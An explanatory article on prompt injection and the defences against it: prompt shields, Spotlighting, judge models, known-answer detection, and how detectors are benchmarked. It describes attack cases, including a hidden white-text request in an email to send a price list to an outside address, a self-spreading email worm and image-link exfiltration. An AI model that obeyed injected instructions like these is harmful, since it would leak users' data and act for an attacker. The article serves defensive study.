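# Guardrails and prompt shields against prompt injection, and why red-team reports should list mitigations rather than enforce them

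## What is prompt injection, and where can a guardrail intervene?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to give it one. The text may sit in a web page, a CV or an email. If the software can search files or send messages, the model may do those things for the attacker.

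Developers respond with guardrails, which are runtime checks around a model that inspect, change or block its inputs, outputs or actions. A common type is the prompt shield, which classifies incoming text as an attack or harmless. (With capitals, Prompt Shields is a Microsoft product.) Criminals already use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

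### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

An application usually gives the model the developer's standing instructions (called the system prompt), followed by the user's request and then any outside material the task needs, such as a web page to summarise. It joins these into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

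Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and illustrated it with a translation service. The developer writes a fixed request to translate the text below, and the program pastes the customer's text underneath. If that text is a request to do something else, the model may follow it instead of translating it.

The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and part of the text runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for the same in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the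 current architecture.

A language model has no separate machinery for commands and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges on their behalf.

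Current chat models receive tags that mark each part of the input as system, user or tool text, and developers train the models to give these roles different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally represent text according to its tag. They trained probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they took user-style text from 200 real conversations and wrapped it in the tool tag. Across four models, the probes gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" at most 20%, which means the style of this text affected its internal representation more than the tag did.

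The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through software) leak a file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the injected command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. The four probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may differ for the largest commercial systems. In another of their tests, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time, except against one small model, where 26% succeeded. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to familiarity with known attacks, which would explain why it fails against unfamiliar ones.

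Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured the weakness without an attacker. They wrote 9,160 test items, each pairing a task with a stray question. In one, the task is to judge the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the stray question asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered the question. They tested each stray question once in the instructions and once in the data. Among the items where the model answers the question in the instructions, the separation score is the share where it does not answer the same question in the data. A model that never followed instructions in the data would score 100%. No model they tested achieved high separation, and rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful.

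One of their examples is a simulated email program running on Phi-3, a Microsoft model. The model's only task was to summarise, and it was instructed never to act on requests found in emails. When a friendly message about a team-building event asked the recipient to confirm receipt, the model sent the confirmation.

Some researchers want to change the model's architecture. An ordinary model gives a word the same internal representation whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a design that represents the two differently from the start. Most defences work around the existing architecture instead.

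### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

A direct injection is one that the user types, as the customer of the translation service might. An indirect injection sits in content that the system reads while working for someone other than the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user.

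Greshake and colleagues built a mock application on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, and looking up an address book. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by placing instructions in parts of a web page that human visitors don't see. The planted instructions steered both systems. In one demonstration, an email containing an injection made the mock application look up the user's contacts and forward the injection to them, so it spread like a computer worm. Bing Chat's interface filtered out some prompts when a user typed them, but Bing Chat accepted the same prompts from a web page. These tests showed that the attack was possible. Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often it worked, though they remark that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

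In indirect injection, the victim is the user, who has done nothing wrong and may never see the injected text. The source of a text is also harder to identify than the terms "direct" and "indirect" suggest, because a user can submit text that someone else wrote. Microsoft identified over 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sends the company's text to the user's own assistant, including a request to remember the company as a trusted source.

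A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by giving advice it would normally refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under his test, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. However, Ho's article for Microsoft, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, uses "jailbreak" for any direct attack. Anyone comparing products therefore has to check which attacks a published figure covers, since a filter that stops jailbreaks typed into a chat window may do little against attacks that arrive by email.

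### Following one message through a mail assistant

Suppose a firm gives its staff a mail assistant that reads 100,000 incoming messages a day, 10 of which carry injections. The assistant can search the firm's files and send mail.

One of the 10 messages looks like a supplier's question about an invoice. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added a request to find the current price list and send it to an outside address. An employee who cannot see the request asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The firm, or the company that supplies its model, can intervene at five points.

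1. Before the model. A prompt shield scores the message on arrival, and the application can withhold it from the model. The shield also has to score the 99,990 harmless messages, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, matters as much as the attacks it catches.

2. In the prompt. The application can mark the message as untrusted before joining it to the rest of the input. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around the outside text, threads a special character through it, or encodes the whole of it. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in text that carries the mark.

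3. In the model's training. The developer can train the model to put genuine instructions ahead of anything in the data that resembles one. This happens long before the message arrives, so it is not a guardrail in the strict sense, but it affects how many injections the guardrails have to stop.

4. At the output. The application can inspect the summary before the employee sees it. One thing to remove is an image link to the attacker's server with company data written into the address, because the employee's browser would send off the data merely by loading the picture. Some systems give the inspection to a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's input, output or action is acceptable.

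5. At the tool call. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as searching the files or sending an email. The application can refuse to mail files to outside addresses, or hold each message until the employee approves it. It can also take the sending tool away whenever a stranger's text is in the input. David C recommends a rule of this last kind, under which a model that processes someone's text has only the privileges one would give that person.

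The price list leaves the firm only at the fifth point. If the assistant could only summarise mail, the same injection might still distort a summary, but it could not send a file. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

### Preventing, detecting and limiting the impact

Microsoft sorts its defences by purpose in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The system prompt and Spotlighting are for prevention, as they make the model less likely to follow an injection. Prompt Shields is for detection, which means catching an injection before it influences the output. The remaining defences are meant to keep injections that get through from doing harm, and include access permissions, blocks on known ways of leaking data, and asking for the user's consent before a risky action. Microsoft's list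 does not include training the model, the third point in the mail example.

Independently of the first division, defences can be probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. Prompt Shields and Spotlighting are both probabilistic, because each depends on a trained model responding correctly to text that may be new to it. A deterministic defence rules out a stated outcome whatever the model does. For example, if the mail assistant's software has no function for sending to outside addresses, an email cannot make the assistant send messages to them, however it is worded.

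Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through image links of the kind described above, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and then took similar steps against related ones, such as certain untrusted links. The model could still fall for the injection, but the data could no longer leak by that route. The guarantee covers only that outcome, so a ban on image links does not prevent an injection from causing a false summary. Microsoft calls deterministic detection of indirect injection an open research problem, so detection offers no such guarantee at present.

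The usual advice is therefore to combine several layers. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It also warns that probabilistic layers sometimes block legitimate actions, runtime monitoring can slow the system down, and the defenses need ongoing tuning.

### What testers find, and what happens to it

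A firm that has installed such layers still needs to know whether they work on its own system, and the direct way to find out is to attack that system. A red team is a group of people who, with the owner's permission, attack a system to expose its weaknesses, often using automated tools. A finding is the team's record of one demonstrated weakness, including the evidence for it and the conditions under which it appeared. A mitigation is a change that would make the attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Enforcing a mitigation means activating it on a live system, so that it blocks or alters real traffic or actions.

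Suppose the firm's red team sends the white-lettered message 50 times and the price list gets out 12 times. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts that reach their goal, is 24%, and the record of those trials is a finding. A rule that forbids the assistant to mail files outside the firm would be a mitigation. The rule becomes enforcement once it starts blocking mail, including price lists that the sales staff meant to send to customers. The tool that ran the trials could describe the rule in its report and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the mail system, or it could enforce the rule itself.

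## How does a prompt shield decide that a text is an attack?

Most prompt shields are small language models retrained as classifiers. In the mail assistant, the shield would usually receive only the message, without the employee's request or a list of what the assistant can do.

### From a message to a label

The developer starts with a large collection of texts, each labelled as an attack or as harmless. According to HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, one public collection has 262,000 training examples, half of them injections, though the injections use a fairly narrow range of techniques. Meta trained its open detector, Prompt Guard 2, on public datasets of ordinary web text, user prompts and known attacks, along with synthetic injections and material from red-teaming earlier versions, according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*.

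The developer then trains an encoder on these examples, which is a language model that reads a whole passage at once and converts it into numbers instead of continuing it word by word. Prompt Guard 2 and the open detector from the security company Protect AI both use DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft. Training penalizes the encoder more the lower the probability it gives the correct label. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a second penalty for overconfident scores on harmless text, to reduce false alarms on kinds of text that the training data did not contain.

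When a message arrives, the shield splits it into tokens. An encoder accepts only a fixed number of them at a time. For Prompt Guard 2 the limit is 512, or roughly 400 English words, and Meta advises developers to cut longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. For each segment the encoder produces one number for "attack" and one for "harmless", here a and h, and a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

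score = e^a / (e^a + e^h)

In an example from Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit request to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. Finally, the shield compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5, and labels the text an attack if the score reaches it.

A shield scores a long message in segments and usually keeps the highest score. A request hidden below the signature then counts as much as one in the first line. But every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If the shield wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, a harmless message of ten segments has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of triggering an alert. To keep the rate at 1% per message, the developer would have to lower the rate per segment to about 0.1%.

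The real increase in false positives is probably smaller, because segments of the same message resemble each other. In the experiments in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the false positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 still rose with document length, even though the detector ranked attacks above harmless documents almost perfectly.

### What each product looks for

Meta distributes Prompt Guard 2 with LlamaFirewall, its open-source guardrail toolkit, in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table, which gives each token its starting numbers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists the full sizes as 279 million and 71 million. The smallest model that Ye and colleagues probed is still about 70 times as large as the larger version of Prompt Guard 2.

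The detector is fast because it is small. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19.3. If each of the mail assistant's 100,000 daily messages fitted into one segment and the processor handled them one at a time, the larger version would need about 2.6 hours a day and the smaller one 32 minutes. Meta evaluated both versions in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, but the smaller one is weaker outside English because its underlying encoder had no multilingual training.

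For Prompt Guard 2, Meta defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for instructions embedded in data. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this broader aim caused too many false positives because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. The white-lettered request in the supplier's email asks for a price list and need not mention any earlier instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 could label it harmless and be correct by Meta's definition.

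Microsoft's Prompt Shields covers a wider range of attacks. One shield checks what users type for attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversation turns, role-play and encoded text. A second checks documents, for which Microsoft also lists commands to gather information, commit fraud, spread malware or make the model unusable. The price-list request would count as information gathering. But a customer may send the sales staff almost the same sentence for honest reasons, so the shield has to determine from the text whether the writer is addressing a person or the assistant.

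Prompt Shields is a hosted service, so the application sends the text to Microsoft and waits for a result. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the service accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* says the company trained and tested the service on eight languages, including Chinese and Japanese, and that quality may vary in others. Google Cloud offers a similar hosted filter, Model Armor.

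Protect AI's detector, like Prompt Guard 2, is a model that a firm can download and run itself. Liu lists the second version of Protect AI's detector as having 184 million parameters and a limit of 512 tokens. In his tests, he truncated longer texts to that limit, so the detector would not have processed an injection late in a long document.

### Ten attacks among 100,000 messages

Suppose the mail assistant's shield detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. If 10 injections and 99,990 harmless messages arrive in a day, the shield catches 9.5 of the injections on average and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the harmless messages. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts are real attacks.

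In general, if p is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

For the mail assistant, p is 0.0001, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about 105 to 1. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one false alarm per 10,500 harmless messages.

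A firm can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's preprint about its own detector, reports results for two thresholds on 12,111 samples from public benchmarks. The table below applies the paper's rates to the mail assistant.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught per day | Harmless messages flagged per day |
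|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 95.4% | 1.0% | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Lower | 98.9% | 4.2% | 9.9 | about 4,200 |

With the lower threshold, the firm would catch roughly one more attack every three days but would also get 3,200 more false alarms a day.

On the vendor's own test data, 99.6% of the alerts at the higher threshold were real attacks. Precision is so high there because attacks make up about 73% of the samples, judging from the baseline that Goehausen and Sousa report. At the same detection and false positive rates, under 1% of the mail assistant's alerts would be real.

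Some vendors advertise much lower false positive rates. Goehausen and Sousa note that Lakera, a competitor, claims 0.1 to 0.2%. That figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with calibration for each customer. At 0.1%, the mail assistant's staff would still see about 100 false alarms a day, alongside 9 or 10 real ones.

Harmless text is far more common than attacks, so researchers now often report how many attacks a detector catches when its false positive rate is fixed at a low value, usually 1%. *PromptShield* (2025) introduced a benchmark that judges detectors this way, on the grounds that many existing detectors were not ready for practical use.

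### Meta's own tests

Meta measured Prompt Guard 2 on a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, which it assembled from datasets it had not used in training. At a 1% false positive rate, the larger version detected 97.5% of the English attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. The first Prompt Guard detected 21.2%.

Despite this improvement, the AUC, another common measure, changed little. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first Prompt Guard already had an AUC of .987, and Meta's model card lists .998 for the larger new version (the LlamaFirewall paper reports .98). The old model ranked most attacks above most harmless texts, but enough harmless texts scored near the top that a threshold that limited false alarms to 1% missed nearly four attacks in five.

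Outsiders cannot repeat this test, and Meta published no competitors' scores on it. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents perform 97 tasks, such as managing a bank account or a calendar, while some of the data they read contains injections. Instead of running the agents again, they used published transcripts of ten models. Each model had done the tasks once without attacks and once with an injection worded as an important message. The researchers ran the detector over the user and tool messages in these transcripts. They counted a successful attack as stopped if the detector flagged its transcript, and a task completed without an attack as lost if the detector flagged that transcript.

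Without a detector, 17.6% of the injection attempts succeeded. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 reduced this to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0%. The smaller version reduced successful attacks by 41% without reducing the share of tasks completed.

Meta also compared detectors at thresholds that each reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. The larger version prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4% and Protect AI's detector 22.2%. In the first comparison, the larger version's reduction was 57%, with a 1.5% loss of usefulness, so part of the difference between Meta's two headline figures comes from the threshold.

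This test favoured Prompt Guard 2 because the injection openly addresses the model and claims priority over its task, which is close to what Meta trained the detector to find. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo covers a narrow class of attacks and that Prompt Guard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied ones. They recommend adding a judge model, which can compare the agent's actions with the user's request.

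### Cloud filters at their strictest settings

Downloadable detectors are easier to test than commercial services. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, without naming them. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The team finished its tests before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have changed considerably since.

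Unit 42 turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting and sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from a public benchmark, and human reviewers had confirmed that each had worked before. The table shows how many prompts the input filters blocked.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Of these, code reviews | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) |
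|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Most of Platform 3's false alarms were mathematics questions. All three platforms blocked some harmless requests to review code, and these accounted for every false alarm on Platforms 1 and 2. One blocked prompt contained an ordinary Python program for drawing 2D and 3D charts. Unit 42 suspects that the filters mistake certain keywords or formats in code for an exploit. A software company using Platform 2 could therefore see a false-alarm rate far above the overall 0.6%.

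We can learn little from these results about the mail assistant's 10 injections, because all the attacks were jailbreaks in the user's own prompt. Unit 42 also switched on filters for hate speech, violence and other content, so the figures measure each platform's filters together, not its prompt shield alone.

### Testing detectors on what agents read

An agent's shield checks a lot of text that isn't written as prose, such as database records, calendar entries and confirmation messages. In October 2026, Liu, at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested fifteen open detectors on such text. He replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. He used no language model and included no attacks in the first replay, so he knew that every output was harmless. He then planted injections in the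 data and repeated the calls. He used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks, for comparison.

The table gives some of his results as percentages, with false alarm rates at each detector's default threshold and detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
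|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, so a test on ordinary prose would not have revealed its problem with tool outputs. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs, and a single task often needs several tool calls. By that count, Protect AI's false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard, an academic detector, gave its highest score to a message that only confirmed a password update.

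Meta's models rarely raised false alarms, which supports its claim to have reduced them. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the larger version detected 69.4% of the AgentDojo injections, compared with 97.5% of the jailbreaks in Meta's private test. Liu's lower figure is more relevant to a firm with an agent, because his injections were inside the data that tools return.

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and almost last on AgentDojo. Liu traced this to its training data, which contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The same data includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that he planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Having seen an instruction in training did not help PIGuard detect it inside tool outputs, where it caught 52.1% of injections with familiar instructions and 55.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. The Horizon-Labs detector, which led on both agent benchmarks, had been trained on instructions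 planted in documents and tool responses, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in the sources he checked.

Even small changes in format affected the results. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. Some differences in detection were more related to the attacker's goal. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the BIPIA injections that ask the model for an unrelated but harmless task.

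Other researchers have also found that published scores are too optimistic. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that the usual practice of training and testing on the same sources inflated the AUC by 8.4 percentage points, compared with testing on a dataset the classifier had never trained on. Knostic re-tested Protect AI's first detector in *Revolutionizing Prompt Injection Detection* and measured 90% accuracy instead of the published 99.99%, though Knostic was promoting its own detector.

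Liu's detection rates are probably higher than the same detectors would achieve in live use. He tested them on a fixed set of public attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more attacks past it. He also chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts he then used to test the detector, whereas a firm has to choose its threshold before the messages arrive.

### Why a separate threshold for each dataset flatters a detector

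The choice of threshold can distort a comparison even when the test data is new. Suppose a detector gives harmless emails scores up to 0.3 and malicious emails scores above 0.4, while harmless code scores up to 0.6 and malicious code above 0.7. An evaluator who sets the threshold at 0.35 for emails and 0.65 for code will report perfect results on both. But a firm that uses one shield for all incoming text needs a single threshold. At 0.35 the shield would flag some harmless code, and at 0.65 it would miss some malicious emails.

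The evaluator also needs the correct labels to find the best threshold for each dataset, and a live system doesn't have them. With a small dataset, the best threshold may depend heavily on chance.

Goehausen and Sousa criticise this practice and use one threshold for all 16 of their datasets. The choice of threshold can change which detector scores higher. On a BIPIA sample of 125 texts, their detector had an F1 score of 80.2% at the common threshold, 7.8 points behind the best competitor. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. When they reset the threshold on the same sample to match a competitor's false positive rate, their detector's score rose to 91.9%, putting it 3.9 points ahead. Matching the rates is a reasonable way to compare two detectors, but Goehausen and Sousa concede that choosing the threshold on the test data slightly overstates the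 result.

Detectors are also hard to compare when one has a tuned threshold and another keeps its factory setting. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes both kinds and makes claims about relative performance only for detectors whose thresholds were set the same way. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) chose each model's threshold on separate validation data and kept it fixed for every test. No family of detectors led on every test, and the detectors that were best at ranking attacks above harmless texts did not always catch the most attacks at a low false positive rate. A buyer would learn more from testing the candidates on a sample of the firm's own mail, with the thresholds set beforehand.

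### The label and the block

A shield outputs a label or a score, and another part of the application decides what to do with it. In Microsoft's service, for example, each response contains one value for whether the shield detected an attack and another for whether the service filtered the text. When the shield detects an attack, the service stops the text if the developer has chosen "block", or records the detection and lets the text through if the developer has chosen "annotate". Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate" as one way to deal with false positives.

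ai-tool-guard, a small open-source library, can respond to the same suspicious score by refusing a tool call, sending it to a person for approval or logging it, as described in its *Injection Detection* documentation. Logging is the default, and the documentation recommends it for tuning the detector before enforcing anything stricter. The model card of *Prompt Guard 68M*, which Liu tested under the name Sheltron, describes the detector's output as a signal for policy and approval systems. It tells developers to enforce permissions separately, at the point where the agent acts.

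For the mail assistant, this decision determines how much harm 1,000 false alarms a day would do. If the application withholds every flagged message, 1,000 legitimate emails a day will be missing from the staff's summaries. If it lets the assistant summarise a flagged message but removes the sending tool while that message is in the input, most employees will notice nothing, and a correctly flagged injection still can't make the assistant send out the price list.

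The application also needs a rule for when the shield returns no result. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway, a program that passes requests between an application and its model and can call Microsoft's service on the way. By default, the gateway blocks the request if that call fails or exceeds the time limit, which is three seconds in the example configuration. An outage at the shield would therefore also stop the mail assistant. A firm can reverse the setting to keep the assistant running, but messages would then pass unchecked by the shield during an outage.

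## Can a second language model do the checking?

A prompt shield usually does not see the employee's own request, which would often show that something is wrong with the supplier's email. If the employee asked for a summary of the morning's messages, an instruction in the email to send a file to a stranger does not match that request.

The developer gives a judge model the user's request, the conversation so far and the action the agent is about to take, with written instructions for assessing them. The judge can therefore catch an injection with no suspicious wording, as long as it leads to an action outside the user's task. The judge has much less to compare when an injection only puts a false figure into a summary.

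### How AlignmentCheck assesses an action

AlignmentCheck is the judge in Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as experimental. It runs after each step the agent takes:

1. The software collects the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and the action the agent has just chosen, including the reasoning the agent wrote down for it.
2. It inserts these into a fixed template with instructions and a few worked examples, and sends the result to a large language model.
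3. The model describes what the agent is doing, reasons about whether this serves the request, and answers true or false to the question of whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal.
4. If the answer is true, the software stops the agent.

Under its instructions, the judge should flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request and would have some effect, and should pass it when in doubt. In one AgentDojo transcript, the user asks the agent to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent fetches one of the sites, and the judge accepts this. The agent then fetches a site the user never mentioned, and the judge flags it. The two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

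Meta tested the judge on 600 scenarios in a simulated smartphone, half of which contained injections. Running on Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, the judge detected over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran it on the AgentDojo transcripts they had used for Prompt Guard 2. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
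|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 7.5 | 47.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9 | 43.1 |
| Both | 1.8 | 42.7 |

AlignmentCheck stopped about 84% of the attacks that would have succeeded, far more than Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged about one in ten of the tasks that the agents had completed properly. With both in use, 1.8% of attacks still succeeded. That figure would have been about 1.2% if the two made their mistakes independently, which suggests that some attacks are hard for both. All the transcripts predated the test, so none of the attacks was written with a judge in mind.

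The judge has to be a large model. With two smaller Llama models, AlignmentCheck still blocked attacks but stopped so many harmless tasks that the agents lost much of their usefulness. In one published example, an injection makes a shopping agent list saved apartments. The smallest judge, with one billion parameters, correctly flagged this, but its explanation was about a product search, not the action under review.

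### OpenAI's two checkpoints

OpenAI released its own toolkit, Guardrails, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a judge that checks whether a tool call fits the user's request before the tool runs. A question about the weather in Tokyo justifies a weather lookup but not a bank transfer. After the tool runs, the judge checks the result, and would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

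The judge returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that something is wrong, and the guardrail acts if that confidence reaches a threshold (0.7 in the example configuration). OpenAI says the guardrail by default rejects the flagged call or result and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. The developer can choose to halt the agent instead.

OpenAI has published two very different sets of results. The earlier version of its *Prompt Injection Detection* reports a test on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. At a 1% false positive rate, the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, detected 98.6% of the misaligned actions. The later version uses 949 attacks and 97 harmless samples from AgentDojo, plus 537 synthetic attacks. At the same false positive rate, the default judge detected none of the attacks, and GPT-5 detected 58%.

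The detection rate of zero is less alarming than it looks, because the test had only 97 harmless samples. One false alarm among them already exceeds the 1% limit, so a single harmless sample with a top score can bring the detection rate down to zero. At a less strict threshold, the default judge found 95% of the attacks, and 99.9% of its alerts were real. The 99.9% is flattering because attacks outnumbered harmless samples by about 15 to 1. To estimate its own false alarms, a firm would need to run the judge on thousands of harmless tool calls from its own agent.

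Judges are also slow compared with a shield such as Prompt Guard 2. OpenAI reports a median delay of 1.5 seconds per check for the default model and 4.0 seconds for GPT-5. One GPT-5 check in twenty takes longer than 6.7 seconds. A task with four tool calls needs eight checks, which would add about 12 seconds with the default model if they ran one after another.

Each check is also another model call to pay for. OpenAI's sample response lists 205 tokens, but a check on a long document would use far more. To save tokens, the judge leaves out its written reasoning by default. OpenAI found that this also reduced the median delay by 40% on average without making detection worse.

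### The choice of judge

A firm that does not want to send its mail to an outside provider can run a judge on its own computers. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested three small models, all given the same instructions for recognising prompt injections, on 5,000 attack emails from a public hacking contest and 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The models saw only the text, without a user's request to compare it with.

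| Judge | Attack emails detected (%) | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8 | 9.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4 | 0.9 |

Wu and Maslowski had tuned the instructions on Gemma, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage. They then tried a courtroom arrangement, in which one model argues that the text is an attack, another that it is harmless, and a third decides. With Gemma, false alarms fell to 26.4%, but detection also fell, to 73.8%. With Llama, detection dropped to 14.9%. All the attacks were static. A check on a local machine could take several seconds.

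The same judge may also give different answers to the same question. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai had a small open judge called FlowJudge assess about 13,000 tool calls three times. Agreement between any two runs was only 0.26 or 0.27, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. One correct tool call scored 1, 2 and 1 out of 2, and the explanations contradicted one another. The test covered faulty tool calls, which FlowJudge's developers had not trained it to assess, and included no attacks. Still, anyone testing a judge should run each case several times.

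### Testing whether a text redirects a model

A developer can give a text to a model and observe whether the text diverts the model from its task, instead of asking the model for its opinion of the text.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an existing method called known-answer detection. The detector generates a random string, the secret key. It tells a language model to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows, and then adds the incoming email. If the key is missing from the model's reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email, so the detector flags the email. Otherwise the email passes. An attacker can't just include the key in the email, because it is secret.

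A model that resists injections makes a poor detector, since it will repeat the key even when the email contains an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detecting model to be easier to inject. An algorithm searches for injections that would hijack the application's main model but still leave the key in the detecting model's reply. The developers then adjust the detecting model so that it fails to repeat the key for those injections but still repeats it for clean text, and the two steps alternate. The detecting model's vulnerability does no harm because it does none of the user's work.

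In tests with seven kinds of task and nine known attacks, DataSentinel wrongly flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of attacks. Ordinary known-answer detection wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean text and missed up to 21% of attacks optimised by an algorithm. DataSentinel is weaker when the attacker wants the same task done with a different result. A spammer targeting a spam filter, for example, only needs the answer "not spam" and may get it without planting a new instruction.

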